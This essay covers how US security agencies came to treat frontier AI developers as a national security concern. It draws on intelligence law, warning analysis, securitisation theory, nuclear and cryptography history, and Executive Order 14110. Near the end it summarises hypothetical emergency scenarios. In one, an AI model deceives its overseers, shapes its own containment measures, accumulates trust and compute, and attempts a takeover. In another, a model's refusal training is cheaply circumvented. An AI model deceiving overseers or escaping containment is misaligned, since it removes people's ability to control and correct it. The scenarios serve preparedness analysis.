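# Advanced AI as a national security concern: how intelligence and defence agencies came to watch AI developers

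## What it means for a security agency to treat a company as a strategic concern

In 2026 the United States government began to treat the companies that make the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models as a national security concern. Its agencies tested unreleased models in classified settings, restricted the export of one American company's models and designated a domestic developer a supply-chain risk. In October President Donald Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a federal task force on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

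A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in the United States. A security agency treats such a company as a strategic concern when it continually tracks the company's abilities, plans and weaknesses because it expects them to affect the country's safety. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Clayton called AI a "national security issue" in a September interview.

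Clayton's post is Director of National Intelligence. The Director heads the Intelligence Community, the group of American agencies and departmental offices that gather and analyse intelligence, and is the President's principal adviser on their work. *Executive Order 12333*, which Ronald Reagan issued in 1981 and George W. Bush amended, most extensively in 2008, sets out the basic division of work among them. Under it the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collects foreign intelligence, partly through human sources, and has no domestic security functions. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications and other electronic signals. It also helps protect the government's most sensitive computer systems, which gives it a second reason to care about AI models that can find flaws in software. Inside the United States, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) coordinates counterintelligence,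 the work of detecting and stopping foreign spying, theft and sabotage.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is not part of this group. It is a civilian body in the Commerce Department that tests AI models with their developers.

### How an agency decides what to watch

Intelligence officers describe their work as a cycle. Political leaders set priorities, agencies collect information on them, and analysts assess what it means. The assessments go back to the leaders, whose next questions restart the cycle. Executive Order 12333 assigns responsibility for each step. The President sets the priorities, and the Director of National Intelligence turns them into specific questions, called requirements, and tasks agencies with answering them. Analysts are to draw on all suitable sources, including public ones, and to represent alternative views accurately. The Director must then ensure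 that the results reach other agencies and military commands without delay.

Suppose a President made foreign AI progress a priority. The Director might ask how soon a particular foreign laboratory could train a model that breaks into well-defended networks without human help. The NSA could search intercepted messages for the answer, the CIA could try to recruit someone who knows the laboratory, and analysts could read its papers and estimate how many chips it owns. The analysts might conclude that such a model was likely within two years, and say how confident they were. If they later cut the estimate to three months because of new information, they would be responsible for issuing a warning.

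Collectors and analysts are scarce, so the first step determines much of what an agency later knows. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, describes American agencies as "hardwired to fight terrorism" since the attacks of September 2001, even as great-power rivalry and cyber threats grew. The 2008 text of the order also places special emphasis on terrorism, along with espionage and weapons of mass destruction, and does not mention AI. This omission was never a legal obstacle, because the order's definition of national intelligence covers any matter bearing on national or homeland security. A President can change the priorities without asking Congress, but adding a new one takes attention away from an old one.

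### What an alarm is worth

Agencies rarely see a threat directly before it arrives, so they rely on a method called indicators and warning. Analysts list in advance the observable signs that would precede a threat, watch for them, and alert decision-makers when enough appear. Before an invasion, the signs might include cancelled leave and field hospitals near a border. For a foreign AI project, they might be large purchases of chips, a sudden end to publication, or the move of well-known researchers to a military institute. Each of these also has innocent explanations, so an alarm is evidence of a threat but seldom proves it.

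A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much evidence. Say that a given threat is present in 5% of the cases an agency watches, that the indicators raise an alarm in 80% of the cases where it is present, and that they also raise one in 10% of the cases where it is absent. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 contain the threat, and 40 of those set off the alarm. The other 950 do not contain it, and 95 of those set off the alarm too. The agency hears 135 alarms, of which 40 are real:

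P(threat given alarm) = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

An alarm therefore raises the probability of a threat from 5% to about 30%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to a little over 1%. Most alarms are false, even though the indicators detect four threats in five, because harmless cases are so much more common.

The agency could make its alarms more trustworthy by demanding stronger signs. If that cut the false-alarm rate to 2% and the hit rate to 50%, an alarm would mean a 57% chance of the threat, but the agency would now miss 25 of the 50 real cases where it used to miss 10. Agencies usually prefer the false alarms, because the two errors differ in cost. If a response would fully prevent the harm, then at a 30% probability it is worth making whenever it costs less than 30% of that harm. For a surprise attack, and a first response that consists of looking harder,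 this is an easy test to pass. A second, independent sign of the same quality would raise the 30% to about 77%, which is why looking harder is usually the first response. (Independence is a demanding assumption. Chip purchases and researcher moves may both follow from one ordinary business decision.)

Warnings about an AI company raise two difficulties. First, the prior probability of danger is hard to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. If the prior is 1% instead of 5%, the same alarm means only a 7% or 8% chance that the danger is real. Analysts of military attack can estimate priors from a long history, but there is hardly any history of dangerous AI models. Second, a false alarm can harm the company as well as the agency. Wrongly suspecting a foreign army mostly wastes the agency's own effort and loses it some credibility with the people it warns. But if the agency wrongly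 suspects a domestic company and the government acts, the company may lose customers, contracts or months of work, so the threshold for acting should be higher to reflect that harm.

### Asset, supplier, source of danger

A developer can concern an agency in three ways, and the government's response depends heavily on which one officials have in mind.

A security agency can treat an AI company as an asset to protect from foreigners. The most valuable part is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because whoever copies them has the model. Clayton took this view in October 2026 when he said that companies and government alike "need to be wary" of espionage (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*). Days earlier, prosecutors had announced the arrest of an OpenAI software engineer, a Saudi national, alleging that he hid a recording device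 in an office where the company held confidential meetings, some about its work with government. The allegation is unproven, and Frudd reports no charge that a foreign state directed him, but Clayton cited the case as a reason why winning the AI race was a national security matter. Agencies that see a developer as an asset protect it through counterintelligence: briefings on foreign methods, checks on staff, tighter security around the weights, and prosecution of thieves.

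An agency that buys and relies on a developer's models sees the company as a supplier. It worries about whether the models work, whether an adversary could have tampered with them, and whether the company might refuse certain uses or withdraw the service. Agencies normally address these risks through contract terms and audits. The most severe remedy is a formal finding that the supplier endangers government systems, which restricts the use of its products in government work.

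The developer's own products or conduct may also cause harm. According to Frudd, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the Iranian regime had used the company's models to track and target US Navy ships. In other cases that year, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into outside computer systems without a foreign state's involvement. The government can respond to such dangers with tests before release, limits on who may use a model and, in extreme cases, an order to withhold it.

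When officials call an AI developer "a national security concern", they may mean that it is an asset to protect, a supplier the government depends on, or a source of danger. One company can be all three, and measures that address one concern can then interfere with another. Testing by outsiders gives more people access to a secret model, which makes it harder to protect. A finding against a supplier may weaken a company whose lead over foreign rivals the government wants to preserve. An agency that depends on a developer's model for daily work also has a motive to judge the model's dangers leniently.

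### The line between foreign and domestic collection

American law treats a laboratory in Beijing very differently from one in San Francisco. Executive Order 12333 defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations and persons, or of international terrorists. The CIA and the NSA exist to collect it, secretly if necessary. The order gives special protection to "United States persons", which include any corporation incorporated in the United States unless a foreign government directs and controls it. An American frontier developer therefore has this protection, as individual citizens do.

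An agency may collect, keep or pass on information about a US person only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. Inside the United States, it must use the least intrusive technique feasible. Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence there to learn about the domestic activities of US persons, and the CIA may not conduct electronic surveillance there except for training, testing and countermeasures. Anyone who joins an American organisation, such as an AI developer, on an agency's behalf must disclose the connection to suitable officials of the organisation, unless procedures approved by the Attorney General permit otherwise.

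Executive Order 12333 is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. A later President can rewrite it, and it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) is a firmer barrier because it is a statute. It generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before it wiretaps someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes, and to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, which a developer that answers only to its own shareholders is not.

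Section 702 of FISA does involve American companies in intelligence collection, but as a means of reaching foreign targets. It allows agencies to intercept the communications of foreigners outside the country, nearly 350,000 targets a year (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026). The government can compel American phone companies, internet providers and email services to give access (Grayer, *FISA*, 2026). Agencies also collect messages that Americans send to a target, and for almost two decades lawmakers from both parties have sought to require court approval before officials search for those messages. In April 2026 the dispute left Congress able to pass only short extensions. By 12 June the authority was about to expire after another attempt to extend it failed (Tucker, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026). CBS News' *A key spy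 authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) noted disagreement about what a lapse would mean. The outcome matters less to a domestic developer than it might seem, since Section 702 does not permit agencies to target American companies.

The legal line suits some of the three roles better than others. When the company is an asset to protect, the FBI can open a counterintelligence investigation if it suspects that an engineer works for a foreign service, even inside an American company. A home-grown danger is harder to investigate. If a developer's model turns out to be able to attack a power grid and no foreigner is involved, the most valuable information concerns the domestic activities of a US person, and the rules keep most intelligence agencies from seeking that kind of information. The police and the FBI can investigate a crime, but usually only once there are grounds to suspect one.

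That leaves three main ways to watch a domestic developer beyond reading what it publishes. The company can consent, and the order expressly permits agencies to collect information on that basis. It can sign a contract that gives the government a view of the product. Or regulation can oblige it to report. The regulatory route was narrow in 2026. Congress had passed no law that broadly governed AI, as KUNR notes, although California and some other states had enacted their own measures, and the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September was voluntary. Agencies therefore had to rely mostly on consent and contracts. In both cases the developer can influence what the agency sees, and a developer can withdraw its consent. Consent may also be less free than it looks when the party asking is a large customer with power over the company's exports.

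### Securitisation

Political scientists call the process by which an ordinary policy question becomes a security question securitisation. In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde defined it as presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside ordinary politics. A speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that the survival of some object is threatened. The object is often the state, though it may be an economy or a way of life. The speaker needs the audience's agreement, which makes possible exceptional measures such as secrecy, special powers or the use of force.

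An alarming speech meets the definition only if its audience accepts it. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, stresses the distinction between the attempt, called a securitising move, and a successful securitisation. Clayton's September remark was at most a move. Whether it belongs to a successful securitisation depends on who the audience is and what it has agreed to, and the theory is weak on both points. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* finds that the original book left acceptance vague and that several audiences may disagree. In its example, the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to win the public's moral support but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough. With AI, the relevant audience could be Congress, the courts, the voters or the developers themselves, and a measure that rests on the President's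 existing powers may not need active agreement from any of them.

Not all security language calls for exceptional measures. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examines 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press, and distinguishes two kinds of language in the government documents. One describes an adversary and an urgent threat, and so justifies secrecy and extraordinary action. The other describes risks, meaning harms that might develop from known causes, and justifies precautions such as safety margins and regulation. Either kind of reasoning could lead to a pre-release test, so the test alone does not show which one was behind it.

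According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, an issue is securitised when its portrayal as a threat has persuaded people, whether the actual danger is large, small or absent. Critical Legal Thinking contrasts terrorism, which governments have used to justify mass surveillance and war, with traffic accidents, which kill many more people each year but which societies accept as given. The word "securitisation" often implies disapproval because the scholars who coined it worried about governments escaping normal limits. Some of their critics reply that certain dangers, including climate change, are grave enough that governments should securitise them, because nothing less would mobilise the necessary resources.

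## How governments controlled nuclear physics and cryptography, 1939–2000

People who argue about AI and national security often draw on the history of nuclear physics and cryptography, the science of codes, and the CIA's director has compared AI with nuclear weapons. The United States moved from open publication of nuclear physics in 1939 to state ownership of the nuclear industry in 1946. Its government also tried for over twenty years to restrict civilian cryptography research and products, and gave up most of the effort in 2000.

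### Physicists censor themselves

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each fission released enough neutrons to split further nuclei, a chain reaction would follow, which might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on fission. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed what happened from the physicists' letters and cables.

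In March 1939 Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority, and prominent British physicists agreed too. The scheme failed because Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would keep such a pact, and feared losing credit and funding to whoever broke it. A mistaken press release had also led them to believe that the Americans had already published. On 22 April the Paris team published its estimate of the number of neutrons per fission in *Nature*. This prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began to support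 research.

A second attempt to keep fission research secret succeeded in 1940. The government still declined to act. At a meeting that April, an admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, and from June the editors sent him sensitive fission papers for a committee of scientists to review. Columbia had already withheld one important result, Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite could be used in a reactor. German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

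Szilard made nearly the same arguments in both attempts, but by the second, Germany was overrunning France, so American physicists felt that they were practically at war. The scheme also needed few people's consent, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal.

### The state takes over

The US government was slow to fund nuclear research. According to the official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the Army and Navy transferred the first $6,000 in February 1940. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000, while a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million. Officials decided to enlarge the programme that December, and the Army took charge in June 1942. Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes the secrecy that followed as unprecedented in the United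 States. It applied for the first time to many employees of private companies and universities, and each person was to learn only what their job required.

By the end of the war, the U.S. government had paid for the plants that made fissionable material and was their only customer, so Congress had few private owners to displace. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant that could make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The act abolished patents on inventions useful only for making such material or for nuclear weapons. Contractors could not show an employee secret data until the FBI had investigated that person, and anyone who passed on such data to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

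The act also created a category of information, "restricted data", that covered practically everything about atomic weapons, fissionable material and nuclear power. Information normally becomes classified when an official decides that it should be, but restricted data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, and officials call it "born classified". Quist explains that this applies even to private work done without government money or secrets. A physicist who made such a discovery at home could, in principle, have no right to keep the notes.

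Congress loosened the system in 1954, when companies needed information to build nuclear power stations, but the Commission kept considerable power over them. In the 1960s it asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and they complied. The government could license, guard and inspect a uranium plant, but it had less success controlling information, because several people could reach the same idea independently. In 1979 it obtained an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case when essentially the same information appeared elsewhere.

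### The estimate of July 1949

Secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and American intelligence misjudged how soon it would succeed. Donald Steury (2005) reports in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that in October 1946 analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable, as recorded in the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*.

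In its estimate of 1 July 1949, a joint committee of the CIA, the State Department, the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission kept mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet atomic bomb and gave mid-1953 as the most probable. In a covering note, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote that reliable intelligence now supported what had previously been "educated guesses". A CIA report repeated both dates on 24 August. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later, about ten months before the earliest date.

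American monitoring of the atmosphere detected the first Soviet nuclear test, which came earlier than forecast. On 9 September 1949 the CIA's director told President Truman about abnormal radioactivity over the northern Pacific, and said the leading explanation was an atomic explosion in Asia. But the agency's estimates office was so cut off from its scientific staff that, three days before Truman announced the test, its analysts were still forecasting a first Soviet bomb in mid-1953, according to William Burr in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*.

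The analysts had reasoned mainly from uranium supply. Pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and the analysts assumed that it would work no faster than the Americans had. Yet they had evidence of a much larger programme. In January 1947, reports from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, showed that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. That much pure calcium had no plausible use except making uranium metal, and it could yield up to 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts compared these figures with their estimate of Soviet ore and concluded that the ore could not support so large a programme. But the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that the surveys had missed.

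In indicators-and-warning terms, the sign was specific, well sourced and correct, but the analysts discounted it because they relied too heavily on what they already believed. The office also gave the Soviet bomb little attention. Steury counts about 80 estimates from the office between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the bomb. Analysts who judge a foreign AI project mainly by the chips it is known to own could repeat the mistake, since the project may have more chips than they know of, or may need fewer.

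### Cryptography slips out of the government's hands

Until the 1970s the NSA had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography in the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. Both start from two public numbers, say 23 and 5. One person picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The other picks 15 and in the same way sends 19. Each then raises the number received to the power of their own secret and again takes the remainder. Both get 2, which is now their shared key:

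19⁶ mod 23 = 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2

In a small example of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, an eavesdropper sees the numbers 23, 5, 8 and 19. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, no known method lets an ordinary computer recover the secrets from them in a practical time. The NSA regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history the agency later declassified, although its inventors had used no classified material. No law made codes classified from the moment they were created, and a method short enough to describe in a paragraph is very hard to withdraw once it is in print.

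The government relied on laws written for other purposes. In July 1977 an NSA employee warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that presenting the Stanford work could break export-control law. He acted unofficially, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), and Hellman gave the talk anyway. The Patent Office had firmer powers, because the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets it forbid inventors to disclose their inventions. It sent such an order to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). In April 1978 it sent another to Carl Nicolai and his partners, who had designed a voice scrambler for citizens' band radio. Several companies wanted to sell the device, and nobody told the inventors who had asked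 for secrecy or why, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. After public protests the government lifted both orders within the year.

The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group that included academics and the agency's lawyer proposed that researchers send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse. The plan resembled Breit's system of 1940, but *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article, judges that it failed. Breit's physicists had shared an enemy and had mostly accepted that publication was dangerous, while the cryptographers worked in peacetime and many thought that open research made civilian systems safer. The physicists had also reviewed one another's papers, whereas the cryptographers were asked to submit theirs to an agency with an interest in reading other people's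 messages.

Officials also disagreed among themselves. The government wanted banks and other civilian users to protect their data, and had certified a Data Encryption Standard for that purpose. Some critics alleged that the NSA had improperly interfered in its design. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated and, in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, urged Congress to decide what role the government should have in public cryptology. In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually harm national security.

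### Encryption as a munition

Export control lasted longest. American law classed most encryption software as a munition, so companies needed the same kind of licence as an arms exporter to sell it abroad. For much of the 1990s the government readily approved only weak products, typically with 40-bit keys. A network of ordinary computers could try every possible value of a 40-bit key, since there are only about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰), compared with about 3 × 10³⁸ for a 128-bit key. American software companies had to sell a weaker product abroad or maintain two versions, while their foreign competitors could build strong encryption from the published mathematics.

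On 16 April 1993 the White House offered a compromise. Telephones would contain a chip with strong encryption, called the Clipper Chip, and the government would keep a copy of each chip's key for authorised wiretaps. The scheme was voluntary, and few private customers wanted a telephone whose key the government held. A report by the ACM (1994), the main American society of computer scientists, examines the proposal in detail.

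Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he would need an export licence, and in 1995 he sued. He argued that source code, the text programmers write, is speech, and that requiring a licence for speech violates the First Amendment. A district court agreed, and in May 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals court did too. The appeals court withdrew that opinion a few months later to rehear the case.

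The rehearing never took place, because the government changed the rules. In 1996 it had already moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export strong retail products to most of the world after a single technical review, and let programmers post public source code after notifying the government. Bernstein's case probably hastened this change but cannot fully explain it, since he never obtained a binding appellate ruling. The software industry had also lobbied for years against rules that cost it foreign sales, and strong encryption was by then freely available abroad.

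### Why the outcomes differed

Nuclear technology was probably easier to control than encryption mainly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large plants that a government can own or inspect. Governments could therefore keep control of the technology even after nuclear knowledge spread. Strong encryption needs only a computer and published mathematics, so controlling it depended on stopping the spread of the knowledge itself.

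Control was also easier when the government was the only customer. In 1946 nobody else was buying enriched uranium, so state ownership deprived no business of a market. By the 1990s banks, software companies and online shops all wanted encryption and had reason to oppose restrictions. The nuclear case supports this explanation, since Congress loosened the law once a civilian market for nuclear power seemed likely.

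It is hard to judge from only two cases how much ease of containment and the size of the civilian market each mattered, especially because both factors favoured control in one case and hindered it in the other. Nuclear technology was easy to contain and had little civilian market at first, while encryption was hard to contain and had a large civilian market. AI is interesting partly because it combines these factors differently.

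### The claim that AI must follow

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Jared Grogan, 2026) argues that it is already settled that AI will come under government control. Grogan finds that nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography all did, though in different ways. He thinks the AI companies were naive to expect an exemption.

Grogan's claim can be read in two ways. The narrower reading is that governments control how their own security agencies use a powerful technology. This is true of all five cases, and it gives a government good reason to reject a supplier whose terms it dislikes. But we can learn little about AI in particular from this, because governments also decide which ordinary products, such as lorries, their armies may use. The stronger reading is that the state ends up deciding who may build or buy the technology. Grogan needs something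 like this when he describes government's "historic role" as gatekeeper, but cryptography is a counterexample. He writes that the government subjected cryptography to "mandatory key escrow demands" before it spread out of reach. The government's key escrow programme, Clipper, was voluntary, and encryption's spread beyond the state's reach is evidence against him.

Private funding is the clearest difference between AI in 2026 and nuclear physics in 1946. According to Grogan, investors put $30 billion into Anthropic in a single round in February 2026, valuing it at $380 billion. A government that wanted to own such a company would have to compensate its shareholders, and would be taking over a business it had not built. It could instead regulate the company, as it regulates private nuclear power stations, but that would require a new law or an unusually broad reading of existing ones. Much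 of the government's power over AI companies in 2026 came from being a customer and from voluntary arrangements such as the testing of unreleased models.

AI companies also sell to customers around the world, as software companies did in the 1990s. An order to cut off foreign customers costs the developer revenue and gives those customers a reason to find another supplier. American encryption rules failed partly because good substitutes existed. How far this applies to AI depends on the gap between the best foreign model and the best American one, and that gap changes from month to month.

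Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are the hardest case for the claim. Grogan concedes that weights can spread around the world within hours, and he reports that Chinese institutions had released most of the leading open reasoning models by early 2026. He still counts open weights in favour of state control, because a government that holds a copy does not depend on a supplier who might withdraw it. This helps the government as a user, but every other government, company and criminal group with enough computers can use the same weights, which makes it harder for any state to decide who has the technology.

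The comparison with nuclear technology is stronger for the most capable models, whose developers mostly keep the weights secret. Training one takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the United States already restricts their export to China. A government can count and license chips and data centres, much as it can uranium plants, because they are physical objects. Once someone has published or stolen the weights, though, the model is much more like an encryption program, although running a large one still takes expensive hardware. A government that wants lasting control over frontier AI would therefore have to act before release and keep public models from catching up with secret ones.

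## The argument that security agencies would come to watch AI, 2021–2024

Between 2021 and 2024 several American officials, executives and researchers argued that security agencies would have to follow AI progress closely. Most of them relied on some version of the following argument, though none of them laid it out in exactly these steps:

1. Advanced AI could shift military and intelligence power between states.
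2. A few private firms will build it.
3. States cannot tolerate being surprised by such a capability.
4. Security agencies will therefore monitor those firms, protect them and finally direct them.

The last step contains three separate conclusions. The mildest is that agencies will watch AI developers. A stronger one is that the government will partner with them, sharing its protection and expertise in return for access to their work. The most drastic is that the government will take over and decide what the developers build. A person can consistently accept the case for watching and reject the case for taking over, and some of the people who made this argument did.

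### The evidence for the premises

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in a defence bill for the 2019 fiscal year. The commission published its 756-page final report on 1 March 2021, according to The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they feared that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort" in future conflicts. They pointed out that rival armed forces were adopting AI and that hostile states already used it to spread disinformation. In *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, the commission explained that it thought intelligence would benefit from AI more than any other national security mission, because agencies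 collect far more data than their analysts can read.

This was reasonable evidence that AI would make armies and spies better at their existing work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much stronger claim in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, by about 2030. He thought a lead of a few months in building them might decide a war, and that the whole American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. Nobody had observed anything like this. He based these predictions on past trends in AI and an analogy with the atomic bomb.

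In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a 2024 essay for the Hoover Institution, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues took no position on how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. They defined AGI as systems that match or exceed the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. They argued that governments should prepare because they could not rule out AGI, and because more specialised AI might also produce a dangerous surprise.

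The sources mostly agreed on the premise that a few firms would build advanced AI. In a 2021 letter, Schmidt and Work worried that only a few big companies and powerful states could afford the biggest breakthroughs, because the most advanced research needed rapidly growing amounts of computing power and data. In a 2024 Hoover essay, Zelikow and colleagues wrote that the field might be a "natural oligopoly", and the same year Aschenbrenner expected two or three leading developers. The agreement between the letter and the Hoover essay is weaker evidence than it looks, because Schmidt co-wrote both.

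Both texts also contain reasons for doubt. The letter describes AI as often open-source and spreading rapidly, and the Hoover essay warns that the danger may not come only from a few companies. The essay says that the best open-weight model in late 2024 might be Chinese, and that smaller models trained for a single purpose might also be dangerous. These observations are compatible with an oligopoly if a new ability is expensive to develop but cheap to copy. An agency that watches the leading firms will then learn early what is possible, but not who is using the ability two years later.

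The premise about surprise rests mainly on history. Zelikow and colleagues noted that when technology changes quickly, its pioneers are often the most surprised by how people use it. But the premise only describes what governments want, and a strong motive for watching AI does not guarantee that agencies will do it promptly or well. American intelligence, for example, gave the Soviet bomb little attention despite its importance.

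### From watching rivals to watching American firms

The case for watching AI developers requires little more than the possibility that AI will shift power and the assumption that a government with advance notice can do something useful. The case would hold even if hundreds of firms could build advanced AI, though watching them all would take more resources.

In 2021 the commission was mostly concerned with foreign rivals. It urged intelligence agencies to collect more scientific and technical intelligence on adversaries, and wanted the Director of National Intelligence to appoint an Emerging Technology Collection Executive to coordinate this work. But if the most capable models come from American companies, a government that watches only foreigners will miss the most important developments. Most intelligence agencies can't legally spy on those companies, so the government has to ask them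 for information or require it.

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intention to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that performed very well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or could easily be modified to do so. These tasks included helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

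Companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how the weights were guarded, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

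Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how much computation it plans to use, but not whether the model will be dangerous. The order therefore set provisional thresholds in computing operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre with very fast internal connections.

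The thresholds for models and clusters fit together. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the general limit for a model in

10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real training runs use only part of a cluster's maximum speed. At an illustrative 40%, the run would take about 29 days. Through the cluster rule, the government would therefore learn about machines that could train a reportable model in about a month. The biological limit was a thousand times lower, so the same cluster could pass it in under an hour.

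The amount of computation used to train a model is an imperfect measure of its danger, because a more efficient training method may produce the same ability with fewer operations. The order allowed for this by telling the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly, in consultation with officials including the Director of National Intelligence. Intelligence officials would thus have helped decide which domestic models developers had to report to the Commerce Department, a civilian agency.

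Biden imposed the duty under the Defense Production Act, so he did not have to ask Congress for a new law. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes the act as a Cold War-era law giving the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who rented their computers to train large models that could be used for cyberattacks. The order based these rules on a different law, which covers economic powers in national emergencies.

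Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), less than fifteen months after it was issued.

### What the government would have missed

Even while the order was in force, the government could easily have missed an emergency. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how well the government could detect and respond to three hypothetical crises. They borrowed the method from fields such as counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing exactly what form they will take.

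In their first scenario, a company loses control of an AI system. An earlier model had made the company's research two to three times faster, and a new one makes it ten times faster. Tests suggest the new model is close to reliably deceiving its overseers and may soon be able to break out of the company's secure systems. The safety team asks for a pause, but the managers refuse because they fear a less careful competitor will get ahead. The model then helps design the security measures meant to contain it, and the staff cannot check whether the measures work. It gains the managers' trust and more computing power until it is strong enough to attempt a takeover.

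In the second scenario, the leading American company stops work on a similar model because its safeguards are not ready. A foreign state, probably helped by an insider, steals the weights and continues the work without safeguards.

In the third, a company publishes the weights of a model that can help people make biological weapons. The company has trained the model to refuse requests for such help, and its managers overrule the scientists who doubt that the refusals will hold. Within a few months, someone finds a cheap way around them.

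An intelligence agency would have its usual advantages against the theft. For example, it could notice foreign spies discussing the model and warn the company before they stole it. In the other two cases there may be no foreign conspiracy to discover, and the company's own employees are the first to see the danger. Wasil and colleagues pointed out that the government would not necessarily learn of it under the 2023 order. The order required companies to report the results of formal safety tests, but not to run any. If a researcher noticed something alarming during training, outside a formal test, the company had no duty to report it. The US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, ran its own tests, but it relied on voluntary access and might never see a model that a company used only internally.

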